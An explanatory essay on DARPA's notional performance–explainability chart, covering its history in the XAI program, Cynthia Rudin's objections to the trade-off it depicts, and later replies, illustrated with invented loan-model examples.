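# DARPA's performance–explainability chart and the dispute over the trade-off it depicts

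## What the chart shows and the concepts needed to read it

The DARPA chart plots common machine learning techniques by how well they predict and how well people can understand them. Deep learning sits at the top left, with the best predictions and the least explainability, and decision trees sit at the bottom right. Most viewers see a downward slope and conclude that making a model easier to understand means accepting worse predictions. Researchers call this claim the performance–explainability trade-off, or the accuracy–interpretability trade-off.

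DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research for the US military. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency's explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid university and company teams to build machine learning systems that users could understand and appropriately trust.

Gunning's (2016) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include an early version of the chart, with "Prediction Accuracy" on the vertical axis and "Explainability" on the horizontal. Some of its fifteen labels name families of techniques (neural nets, graphical models, ensemble methods, statistical models), and others name members of those families, such as deep learning and random forests. The word "notional" on the chart means that the positions are illustrative. They did not come from an experiment, which is one of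 Cynthia Rudin's objections in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The program wanted to fill the empty top right corner with techniques that are both accurate and explainable.

### The techniques

A machine learning technique uses past examples to build a model, which takes in facts about a new case and returns a prediction. For example, a bank might use records of old loans to build a model that predicts which new applicants will default.

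A decision tree makes the prediction by asking a series of simple questions, such as whether the applicant's income is below $30,000 and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, an end point that gives the prediction. The training procedure builds the tree from the top down. It tries the available questions, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from everyone else, and repeats the search within each resulting group until it meets a stopping rule. A tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves, which a loan officer could check quickly, but a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) notes that trees with hundreds of nodes are hard to understand and often more accurate than small ones, so the label "decision trees" covers a wide range of the horizontal axis.

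A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, often several hundred, by vote. The procedure trains each tree on a different random sample of the old loans and chooses each question from only a random handful of the columns. A single tree fits accidents of its own sample, but because the trees differ, many of these errors cancel in the vote. Forests usually predict considerably better than one tree, a result that *Mapping the Internet* (2021) traces to work from 1997. They are also harder to follow. In a forest of 500 trees with 200 leaves each, every tree is still a set of plain questions, but an applicant's prediction comes from 500 separate paths.

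Random forests are an ensemble method, which means they combine many models. Gradient-boosted trees are another. Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It is a standard strong method for tabular data, but the chart does not label it separately.

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function whose graph is curved or bent, and passes the output on. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the prediction error. According to a slide in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), units in the first layer of an image-recognition network respond to simple shapes, those in later layers to more complex structures, and those in the last layers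 to abstract concepts. Nobody specifies these shapes or concepts in advance. This is a large part of why deep learning works well on images, where no one knows how to write down good questions beforehand. It also makes the network opaque, because a single weight seldom means anything by itself. Even a small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 12,100 weights between its units.

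The remaining techniques play a smaller part in the dispute. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates two groups of cases with the widest possible margin, which may be a complicated curved surface. Graphical models represent variables as points in a diagram, with links between those that depend on each other and probabilities attached. Most of the chart's abbreviations, and its "Bayesian belief nets", belong to this family. The chart has no label for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability), rule lists or generalized additive models, although "statistical models" could perhaps cover the first. All three are among the models that people who doubt the trade-off most often recommend.

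### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations added afterwards

Rudin describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people already know about the subject. She adds that no single definition will work for every field. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues write in *It's Just Not That Simple* that practitioners generally accept rule-based models, decision trees and linear models as interpretable. A rule list, for example, might read: if the applicant has missed three payments, predict default; otherwise, if income is above $60,000, predict repayment; and so on down to a final "otherwise". A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It gives each input, such as age or income, its own curve and adds up the contributions from all the curves. Anyone can plot the curves and look at them one at a time.

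A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin writes that this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. A secret formula with three terms is a black box to the people scored with it, even though its owner could easily explain it. Only complexity is relevant to the DARPA chart, since secrecy depends on the owner, not the learning technique.

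Post-hoc explanations are accounts of a trained model's behavior that a separate method produces afterwards. They let people keep a black box and still give some account of its decisions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the program's call for proposals, called one such approach "model induction". For a refused loan, the method might make many slightly altered copies of the application, such as one with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, and record the black box's prediction for each. It would then fit a simple formula to those predictions and report which inputs counted most.

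A post-hoc explanation comes from a second, simpler model, which may not match the black box it explains. The black box keeps making the same predictions with the same accuracy, so this approach seems to avoid the trade-off. *Improving Explanations* (2026) lists both the benefit and the drawback. Whether a post-hoc explanation moves a technique to the right on the chart depends on what explainability means. If it means that users can follow the model's own computation, the technique stays where it was.

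The kind of data also matters. Tabular data come in rows and columns, and each column has a meaning: age, income, number of missed payments. A photograph can also be stored as a row of numbers, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing without the pixels around it. A loan officer can make sense of a rule about income but not of a rule about a single pixel. Rudin makes her claim chiefly for data with meaningful columns and grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

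### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It should be measured on cases the model did not see in training, because a large enough decision tree can memorize the training cases.

For example, a model might score five loan applicants for their risk of default. It gives the two who will default scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who will repay 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the bank predicts default for every score above 0.5, it gets the 0.6 and the 0.4 wrong and the other three right, for an accuracy of 60%. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.35, it also catches the defaulter at 0.4, and accuracy rises to 80% with no change to the model.

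AUC avoids the choice of a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. There are six such pairs here. The defaulter at 0.9 outranks all three repayers and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the model orders five pairs of six correctly and its AUC is 0.83. A perfect ordering scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of repayers wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance just described.)

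The two measures can give very different results when one outcome is rare. If 2% of applicants default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody has an accuracy of 98% and an AUC of 0.5. Two techniques can look nearly equal on one measure and clearly different on the other, so anyone making a claim about the size of the trade-off needs to say which measure they used.

### What a measured curve would look like

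To replace the notional chart with a real one, a researcher would fit several models to the same data, measure each one's accuracy on unseen cases, score each one's explainability by some stated rule, and plot the results. Here are five invented models for the loan problem. Their size, as a crude stand-in for explainability, is the number of if-then rules it takes to write them out. (Any tree converts into rules, one for each leaf.)

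| Model | Size in rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 78% |
| B | 9 | 84% |
| C | 30 | 82% |
| D | 400 | 83% |
| E | 6,000 | 85% |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. B dominates C and D because it is smaller and more accurate, so on these two criteria there is no reason to use either. No model dominates A, B or E, so these three form the Pareto frontier. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines the frontier, for equations rather than loan models, as the set of solutions that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

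To match the DARPA chart, accuracy goes on the vertical axis and size decreases from left to right. The frontier starts at E, on the far left, and runs almost level to B, which is one point less accurate but has 5,991 fewer rules. It then drops steeply to A, which is six points less accurate than B and has only five fewer rules. C and D lie below the frontier. Nearly all of the trade-off is between A and B, which are both small enough to read.

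Suppose nobody had fitted B. C and D would then join the frontier, and the plot would descend steadily from 85% to 83%, 82% and 78%, much like the slope that people see in the DARPA chart. The best model with fewer than ten rules would trail E by seven points instead of one. A measured frontier depends on which models people tried, so a better search for small models can flatten it.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in a real experiment, reported in *Agentic-imodels*. They fitted 16 existing techniques to 65 tabular datasets and ranked them by prediction error on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. To measure interpretability, they gave a large language model a printed description of each fitted model and counted how many questions about that model's behavior it answered correctly. The 16 techniques showed a clear trade-off. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model (a large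 network trained in advance on many tables), had an average rank of 0.16, but the language model answered only 17% of the questions about it correctly. Ordinary linear regression predicted much worse, but the language model answered 69% correctly. The researchers then had coding agents search for new techniques. One of these reached a rank of 0.19 with 71% of the questions answered correctly, making it almost as accurate as TabPFN and slightly easier for the language model to interpret than linear regression. However, people might find different models easy to interpret than a language model does.

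### Three questions in one slope

People who argue about the chart are often answering different questions. One is whether a gap exists, meaning that the most accurate model anyone can find for a given problem is harder to understand than some less accurate one. There is a gap among the five loan models, because E is more accurate than B but harder to understand.

The size of the gap also matters. One percentage point is 100 extra correct predictions for every 10,000 applicants, which a bank may value highly or may gladly give up for a model its staff can check. The gap may also be noise, because an accuracy of 85% measured on 1,000 applicants has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A test of that size would hardly be enough to distinguish B from E.

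The third question is whether explainability, the chart's horizontal axis, can be measured. A model's rules are easy to count, but the count can mislead, because a reader who would follow thirty rules about income and age may be baffled by nine about obscure financial ratios. Bell and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can accurately predict and understand a model's output, which has to be tested in experiments with people. Gunning, who managed the program at DARPA, and Aha, of the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the teams' systems, similarly wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that an automatic measure would be convenient but that explanations have to be judged by how much they help human users. Their article also includes the chart, which already gives every technique a position on the explainability axis.

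Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Someone can accept that a gap exists but think it is too small to matter for most tabular problems. Rudin denies that there has to be a gap. She writes that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on data with meaningful columns, and that being able to read a model can help its makers improve the data and get better predictions. Even a large gap in accuracy between two techniques is not evidence that people understand the less accurate one any better. Bell and colleagues point out that people who believe in the trade-off and people who recommend interpretable models because they see little trade-off both assume that shallow trees and linear models are easier to understand than forests and neural networks.

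## Where the chart came from and how its wording changed

The belief behind the chart is at least fifteen years older than DARPA's program. Its best-known early statement comes from Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop the standard way of growing decision trees and later introduced random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a formula for how the data arose, such as a linear regression, and estimates its coefficients, while the other treats the process as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman put both decision trees and neural networks in the second culture and estimated that only 2% of statisticians belonged to it. He argued that the rest had produced irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

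Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and he graded two of his own techniques to illustrate this. He gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a random forest an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. This is roughly the DARPA chart with two techniques on it. Breiman had some support for the prediction grades, because he compared the error rates of trees and forests on a series of datasets, but the interpretability grades were his own judgment.

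Breiman thought that a choice between accuracy and interpretability was the wrong way to frame the problem. In his view, an analyst wants reliable information about how the inputs relate to the outcome, and an accurate model can supply it even if nobody can read the model. For example, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much worse a random forest's predictions became, which indicated how heavily the forest relied on that variable. He was using this kind of post-hoc explanation of a black box well before DARPA asked for more of them.

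A picture of the trade-off appeared in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (2013), a widely used textbook by James, Witten, Hastie and Tibshirani. It plots techniques by flexibility (the range of shapes a technique can fit) on the horizontal axis and interpretability on the vertical. The lasso, a form of linear regression that drops some of the inputs, is at the inflexible, interpretable end. Trees and generalized additive models are in the middle, and boosting and support vector machines are towards the other end. Much like DARPA's chart, the figure slopes downward and plots no measurements. Neither of its axes is accuracy, but a reader who takes "flexible" to mean "accurate" will see something close to the DARPA chart. The book warns that a less flexible technique often predicts better, because a very flexible one can fit chance patterns in the training data.

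Whether DARPA borrowed from either source is unclear. The reference list in its funding announcement includes neither Breiman nor the textbook.

### August 2016

In July 2016, David Gunning described the coming program at a deep learning workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. DARPA posted the funding announcement on August 10, with Gunning as the technical contact. He briefed prospective bidders at Proposers Day the next day.

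In the announcement, Gunning wrote that there is "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. He said that the highest-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. He gave no data or citation for this.

The closest thing to an argument for the chart is a short history earlier in the document. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of those steps to base an explanation on. They were also expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Systems that learned from data worked better but were harder to explain. This history compares logical systems with learned ones. Decision trees are learned too, so it has little bearing on how a tree compares with a neural network, which is what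 the chart is supposed to show.

The chart was in circulation by August 11. Gunning's Proposers Day slides follow the announcement's outline heading by heading, and the chart appears under "Explainable Models", the heading under which the announcement discusses the tension. The chart seems to illustrate the announcement's sentence about that tension.

The slide includes the labels "Learning Techniques (today)" and "Explainability (notional)". Only explainability is marked as notional, although the slides give no scores for accuracy either. The word "today" is hard to reconcile with "inherent", because an inherent tension should persist whatever techniques people invent, but the slide ties the picture to the techniques of 2016. Next to the chart is the program's goal of producing more explainable models while keeping a high level of performance. That goal made sense only if researchers could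 make at least some of the techniques more explainable without reducing their performance.

The sentence about the tension covers machine learning in general, but the program's test problems were narrower. Bidders could classify events in multimedia data, train a simulated autonomous system such as a drone, or do both. The multimedia problems could include structured data, but alongside images and video. Rudin's case against the trade-off is mainly about tabular data, so she and DARPA started from quite different problems.

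### The three strategies

The slides repeat the chart three times, adding one strategy for improving explainability each time.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes how engineers build or train it. On the chart, the aim is to start at the top left and move right. Gunning's announcement lists several early attempts. One traces the activity of a network's units back to the image to show which patterns of pixels activated them. Another attaches the names of concepts to units. A third trains a second network to write a reason for the first network's answer, much as engineers train networks to caption photographs. Gunning's slides from November 2017 include a sample explanation that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white and has a red spot on its crown. Gunning acknowledges in the announcement that the second network can do this without anyone identifying the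 meaningful features inside the first. The explanation could therefore be true of downy woodpeckers but wrong about how the first network recognized this one.

The interpretable models strategy starts at the bottom right of the chart and tries to move up. The first example in the announcement is Bayesian rule lists, a technique that Letham, Rudin, McCormick and Madigan published in 2015. It works roughly as follows:

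1. Collect conditions that occur often in the data, such as a particular diagnosis or age band.
2. Arrange a few of them into a rule list, with a probability (of a stroke, say) for each rule.
3. Score the list by how well it fits the known outcomes, with a built-in preference for few rules and short ones.
4. Search through many other lists for those that score best.

The announcement's other examples include Bayesian program learning, which can represent a handwritten character as a short program of pen strokes. They also include models of cause and effect, and grammars that describe a scene as a structure of parts.

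DARPA wanted to fund such techniques because they are inherently more explainable, "even if their performance is less than optimal". The phrase might be a statement of fact or a concession for the sake of argument, but no number supports it. The announcement cites the rule-list paper with its subtitle, "Building a better stroke prediction model". "Better" meant better than a scoring system that doctors already used, not better than every black box, so the two phrases do not strictly contradict each other. Still, two years before Rudin called the necessary trade-off a myth, DARPA held up her technique as promising and suggested in the same paragraph that it would predict less well than the alternatives.

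Model induction is the post-hoc approach of probing a trained model from outside. The announcement cites a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) as an example and calls the result an "approximate, explainable model". It also suggests that richer versions of model induction might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. The Proposers Day slides left out "approximate", which was back by 2019, so bidders saw a strategy for inferring "an explainable model" from any black box.

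Of these strategies, building interpretable models tests the slope most directly, because it involves finding out how accurate a readable model can become. Deep explanation and model induction can both meet their own goals without showing how accurate such a model can be.

### From "there is" to "there seems to be"

By November 2017, Gunning had renamed the vertical axis from "Prediction Accuracy" to "Learning Performance", with prediction accuracy as one example. The broader term suits the autonomy half of the program, because a simulated drone that learns by trial and error is usually measured by how well it carries out its missions, not by accuracy. The fifteen labels stayed the same.

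The same slides include a simpler version titled "Goal: Performance and Explainability". It drops the names of the techniques and has just two labels, "Today" and "Tomorrow". This makes the program's promise more explicit than in the original chart, but it does not show whether tomorrow's techniques would still involve a trade-off between performance and explainability, even if they started from a better position.

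In 2019, Gunning and Aha weakened one part of the key sentence and strengthened another. "There is an inherent tension" became "There seems to be an inherent tension", and the most explainable methods went from "less accurate" in 2016 to "the least accurate". Decision trees are less accurate if they do worse than deep learning, but they are the least accurate only if they do worse than everything else on the chart, including the simplest statistical models. "Often" softens the sentence in both versions.

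The wording also became more definite. The announcement had referred to a "trade space", a range of design options from which future developers could choose. Gunning and Aha kept that phrase but also wrote of the "performance-explainability trade-off" and used "trade-off" in the chart's caption. They called the chart "notional" in the body of the article but not in the caption or labels, so anyone who copied the figure without the surrounding text would have left out that warning.

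Their account of early AI also changed. In 2016 the stated problems with logical systems were cost and brittleness. In 2019 Gunning and Aha added that these systems had not met users' needs for comprehension, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. If that is right, it creates a problem for the right-hand side of the chart, since decision trees are considered explainable largely because people can follow their inner workings.

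In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues described the tension as something the program had assumed. Matt Turek, who had taken over the program from Gunning, still used the chart in July of that year in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides for the US National Academies. He cut the plot down to deep learning, random forests, support vector machines, Bayes nets and decision trees, and labeled them the state of the art "circa 2016". A second slide adds "XAI Techniques" to the plot. The heading is now "Performance - Explainability Tradeoff (notional)", so "notional" applies to the whole trade-off.

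| Version | Vertical axis | Labels on the chart | Where "notional" appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning, August 2016 | Prediction Accuracy | Fifteen techniques and families | With "Explainability" |
| Gunning, November 2017, simple version | Learning Performance | "Today" and "Tomorrow" | With "Explainability" |
| Gunning, November 2017, full version | Learning Performance | The same fifteen | With "Explainability" |
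| Gunning and Aha, 2019 | Learning Performance | The same fifteen | Only in the article's text |
| Turek, July 2021 | Learning Performance | Five techniques, then "XAI Techniques" | With "Tradeoff" |

DARPA had planned to collect data that could have replaced at least part of the chart. According to the announcement, the program's evaluator would measure the learning performance of each team's system and how well its explanations helped users, and would do the same for existing techniques to establish a baseline. The evaluation that Gunning and Aha described in 2019 focused instead on comparing people who used a system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, plus a control group who used a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. This is a sensible way to test whether explanations help, but it would not show whether people understand a decision tree better than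 a support vector machine. Although Turek counted 12,700 participants in the program's user studies, his chart was still notional.

One result in Turek's slides fits poorly with the idea that explainability has to reduce performance. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used algorithms that its members had developed for explaining image classifiers to check a classifier's first answer. Their method, guided zoom, compares the evidence behind that answer with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and it can correct the answer if the two do not match. Using the explanation algorithms this way raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. It did not make the underlying network any easier to follow, so the technique did not move to the right on the chart.

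### Which picture Rudin reproduced

Rudin's critique reproduces a picture that she calls a "fictional depiction" of the trade-off, and she credits it to DARPA's funding announcement. The credit looks mistaken at first, because none of the announcement's six figures is a trade-off chart. Their captions refer to the program's concept, research emphasis, challenge problem areas, evaluation framework, structure and schedule. The passage on explainable models, where the chart would belong, has no figure.

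The most likely source is the program structure diagram. In Gunning's Proposers Day slides, this diagram includes a small plot with "Learning Performance" on one axis and "Explanation Effectiveness" on the other. The slides follow the announcement closely, and the diagram appears under the same heading in both, so the announcement's version very probably contains the same plot.

Rudin's comments support the same conclusion. She objects that it is unclear which algorithms anyone would run to produce the figure. This objection makes sense for a small plot that names no techniques, but would be odd for a chart with fifteen labels. She also describes the trade-off in the picture as "smooth", which suits a bare plot better than a scatter of names. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes it likely that her credit is correct and that she reproduced the small plot, not the DARPA chart.

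If so, her criticisms apply a little differently to each picture. DARPA did not label the small plot "notional", so she was adding a warning it lacked. Her complaint that the axes have no specific meaning is less convincing for the small plot than for the chart, because the diagram lists what the program meant to measure under explanation effectiveness, including users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system and their performance on a task. The plot may have been a sketch of how the evaluator would compare the teams' systems, not a claim about trees and neural networks. Her broader criticism, of the belief that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, does not depend on either picture, because DARPA asserts an inherent tension in the text of the announcement.

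## Objections to the chart as a figure, and the replies

Rudin (2018) made several objections to DARPA's picture of the trade-off in the workshop paper *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She repeated them and added another in an expanded version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She was probably looking at the small plot in the program structure diagram, but nearly all of her objections also apply to the DARPA chart.

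### Data, units and algorithms

Rudin objects that no data generated the figure. This is true, and DARPA never claimed otherwise. Gunning marked the explainability axis as notional from the start, so a reader who notices the word should not mistake the positions for measurements. But the chart still puts fifteen techniques in an order, and viewers take away that order. Gunning also asserted the "inherent tension" in the text of the funding announcement, without any such disclaimer. The lack of data is therefore a better objection to his claim that the tension exists than to the chart.

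She also objects that the axes have no units. This matters less than it seems to, because a ranking can be useful without them. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by which one scratches which. DARPA had no comparable rule for deciding which of two techniques is more explainable. Even with such a rule, the chart could show only the direction of the trade-off, because anyone can stretch or squeeze an axis that has no units and make the same ranking look like a gentle slope or a steep one. Someone choosing a model also needs to know the size of the gap.

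Rudin doubts that one rule for measuring interpretability could cover every field. The number of conditions or terms in a model is often a sensible measure for tabular data, but a radiologist learns very little from the number of pixels a model uses. Although the lack of a common rule is a good reason not to draw a single chart for all of machine learning, it also makes her own position harder to test. Her spectrum of interpretable models runs from fully transparent ones to those with only a light constraint, such as requiring the prediction to rise whenever a certain input rises. An ensemble of thousands of boosted trees can satisfy that constraint. If it counts as interpretable, finding an accurate interpretable model is easy and shows little.

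Rudin also objects that the figure does not specify the algorithms. She asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. CART never reconsiders a question once it has chosen it. Rudin writes that procedures of this kind might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. When such a tree predicts badly, it is hard to tell whether trees are too simple for the problem or the procedure failed to find a good one, and the chart's label "decision trees" does not distinguish between these explanations.

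This may be Rudin's most useful objection, because researchers can act on it by searching harder for good small models. However, she mentions commercial software from 2017 that looked for optimal trees and reportedly often did no better than CART. She uses this to argue that proprietary software is not necessarily superior, but it also suggests that an old tree algorithm can sometimes fairly represent the whole class.

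### Fixed metrics and manufactured slopes

In a later set of slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin called the figure "phony baloney" and asked whether it assumed a fixed evaluation metric. Her slides include results from a credit-scoring contest that show why the metric matters, although she presents them for a different purpose. The most accurate black box was a set of boosted trees, with 73%, while the one with the highest AUC was a small neural network, with 0.80. IBM's entry, a model that uses only six questions, had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62.

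IBM's model is 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the best black box, a loss many lenders would accept in exchange for a model that fits on an index card. But its AUC is 0.18 lower, which is more than half the distance between the best black box and random guessing. The same model on the same data can therefore show a small or very large trade-off, depending on the metric. A chart with an axis labeled "Prediction Accuracy", or the even vaguer "Learning Performance", obscures the choice of metric.

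In 2019, Rudin added the complaint that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. For example, a researcher could cut a random forest of 500 trees down to 50, then five, then one. Each version would be easier to read than the last and would probably predict less well, so the plot would slope just as DARPA's does. But a bank that wanted a readable model would search for the best small model from the beginning, rather than cut down a large one.

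It is just as easy to hide a trade-off. Rudin warns in her slides that adding obvious cases to a test inflates a model's measured performance. She is worried that this makes black boxes look better than they are, but it also shrinks the gaps between models. Suppose a black box gets 80 of 100 difficult cases right and a rule list gets 70. If the researcher adds 900 easy cases that both models get right, their accuracies become 98% and 97%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to one. People who report that simple models do about as well as complex ones need to show that their test cases were hard enough to reveal a difference.

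### Whether reading a model can reverse the trade-off

Rudin's most ambitious objection is about how people build models in practice. The figure seems to depict several algorithms running on one fixed dataset, but a data scientist normally fits a model, studies the results, corrects or adds to the data, and fits another. A readable model can help with this. Suppose a rule list for the loan problem predicts repayment for everyone with an income of zero. A loan officer who found this strange might discover that the bank's software records a zero whenever an applicant leaves the income box blank. Fixing the error could easily improve predictions more than switching from a rule list to boosted trees.

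Rudin argues that in such cases more interpretability leads to better accuracy. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid.

This argument has a gap, because once the bank has repaired its data, it can train boosted trees on that data too, and they may outperform the readable model again. Iteration is a good reason to use readable models during development, but it does not show that the deployed model has to be readable. Rudin makes a similar concession about black boxes, noting that they can be useful during the process, for instance to find out what accuracy is achievable.

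It is also unclear that only an interpretable model can expose this sort of error. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of x-ray equipment, not the condition of the patient's lungs. She writes that the problem would not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model", meaning a black box with a post-hoc explanation. If so, post-hoc explanations can sometimes start the same cycle of reading and repair. Her case for reversal is most convincing against teams that never examine how their models work.

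### "Not necessary" and "rare"

In the heading of her argument, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. This claim is modest, because a single real problem on which a readable model matches the best black box is enough to establish it. She also makes stronger claims. She thinks simple models often do about as well on data with meaningful columns, and she writes in the workshop paper that she has not encountered a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box, although one could exist. In her later slides, she drops "necessarily" from the heading and adds that most machine learning methods, including sparse models (those with few terms), are equally accurate on tabular data.

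No number of examples can establish these stronger claims, because people choose which examples to report. Rudin's experience is informative but far from a random sample. She designs interpretable models for a living, so she is more likely than most to find a good one, and perhaps to work on problems where good ones exist. Testing whether the trade-off is rare requires comparing models across many datasets chosen without regard to the results.

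DARPA's claim also has a strong and a weak part. Gunning called the tension between performance and explainability "inherent" but wrote only that the highest-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. A top-performing method that is easy to explain is evidence against the first statement but consistent with the second. Rudin could therefore be right that nothing forces a trade-off, and Gunning could still be right about how the popular techniques of 2016 usually compared.

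In fairness to DARPA, it drew the trade-off because it wanted to overcome it. Gunning, the program's manager, labeled his 2017 chart "Today" and "Tomorrow", which suggests he didn't think the trade-off was a law of nature. Rudin and DARPA disagreed more about how to escape the trade-off than about whether it was inevitable. She complains that belief in it has led many researchers not to attempt an interpretable model, and that schools now train people in deep learning but not in interpretable methods. DARPA did invite work on interpretable models, but only as one of its three strategies.

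### A defense of some post-hoc explanations

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, share some of Rudin's doubts about the usual picture of the trade-off but think she goes too far. They write for requirements engineers, who work out what a software system has to do before others build it. They state the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, "increasing the performance of the model necessarily decreases the explainability of the model", and vice versa.

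The words "for some" make this claim much easier to defend than the slope on the chart. One real task with an unavoidable trade-off would make it true, and Rudin could still be right that the trade-off is not always necessary.

Within a task, though, the definition is too strong if taken literally. In the earlier loan example, moving from model D to model B improves both performance and explainability, because B is smaller and more accurate. The definition holds only for models on the Pareto frontier, which is presumably what its authors intend.

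Much of the disagreement with Rudin is about post-hoc explanations, which could shrink the trade-off even if no simple model ever matches a neural network's performance. Rudin asks of DARPA's figure in her slides, "Are they talking about explaining black boxes?" The question is fair because the answer determines where deep learning belongs on the horizontal axis.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the model. An explanation that agrees with a black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and even perfect agreement would not show that the two reach their predictions in the same way. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never used race.

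Crook and colleagues reply that this worry applies mainly to methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and that researchers can test methods that use its internal structure. Their main example is a check by Adebayo and colleagues for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. The check scrambles the network's learned weights and redraws the map. If the map barely changes, it can't show much about what the network learned. Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, passed the check, but another method, guided backpropagation, failed.

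This shows that some methods are better than others, but the check is good at catching bad explanations and much less reliable at confirming faithful ones. Passing it is weaker evidence than Crook and colleagues suggest, because a map that depends on the network's weights can still misrepresent how the network uses them.

Rudin also objects that explanations leave too much out. A saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to a network's output but not how the network uses them, and the maps for a correct label and an absurd one can look almost the same. Crook and colleagues accept that saliency maps are incomplete and point to methods that supply other information. Feature visualization generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, which gives clues to what that part detects. Another method, TCAV, tests how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "striped"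 or "female", influences a classification. Crook and colleagues also argue that a short, incomplete explanation can be better than a complete one, in which a fault might be hard to spot among the details.

Defenders of incomplete explanations are right that they can help find faults. If a heatmap shows that a network is classifying x-rays by a printed word, the hospital has learned something important, even if the heatmap leaves out much else. But if the heatmap looks sensible, the hospital has learned much less, because the fault may be in the part the heatmap omits. The argument therefore supports using such explanations to debug a model more than using them to assure a patient or a defendant that the model is sound.

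### Time as a third dimension

Crook and colleagues' main proposal is to add development time to the performance–explainability trade-off, which they abbreviate as PET. They call the new version PET+. Under PET+, performance and explainability conflict for some real-world tasks among models that developers can produce in the same amount of time, but more time may allow a Pareto improvement, meaning a model that is at least as good as the previous best on both measures and better on at least one. For simplicity, they assume that money and expertise stay the same.

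In an invented example, a bank gives its team one week to build a loan model. The team fits a rule list with quick, standard software and trains boosted trees. The bank then allows five more weeks. The team reads the rule list, finds that blank incomes were recorded as zeros, and corrects them. It also adds a column for the share of income spent on debt payments, runs a slower search for short rule lists, and retrains the boosted trees on the better data.

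| Time allowed | Model | Size in rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Rule list | 12 | 79% |
| One week | Boosted trees | 5,000 | 83% |
| Six weeks | Rule list | 7 | 84% |
| Six weeks | Boosted trees | 5,000 | 86% |

After one week, the bank has to choose between a readable model and four extra points of accuracy. The seven-rule list from week six is smaller and more accurate than both earlier models, so the extra time has improved both readability and accuracy. The bank still has to choose at six weeks, because the retrained boosted trees are two points more accurate than the new list. Comparing the new rule list with the old boosted trees would wrongly suggest that the trade-off had disappeared, because part of the difference came from five weeks of work on the data.

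Crook and colleagues think that Rudin's comparisons are unfair for a related reason. She allows plenty of time for improving an interpretable model but does not ask what a team could learn by spending the same time investigating a black box. In the example, the bank could have spent the five weeks reverse-engineering the boosted trees. The model would still have 5,000 rules afterwards, so the bank would need to measure progress by something other than the number of rules, such as how often loan officers correctly predict what the model will do.

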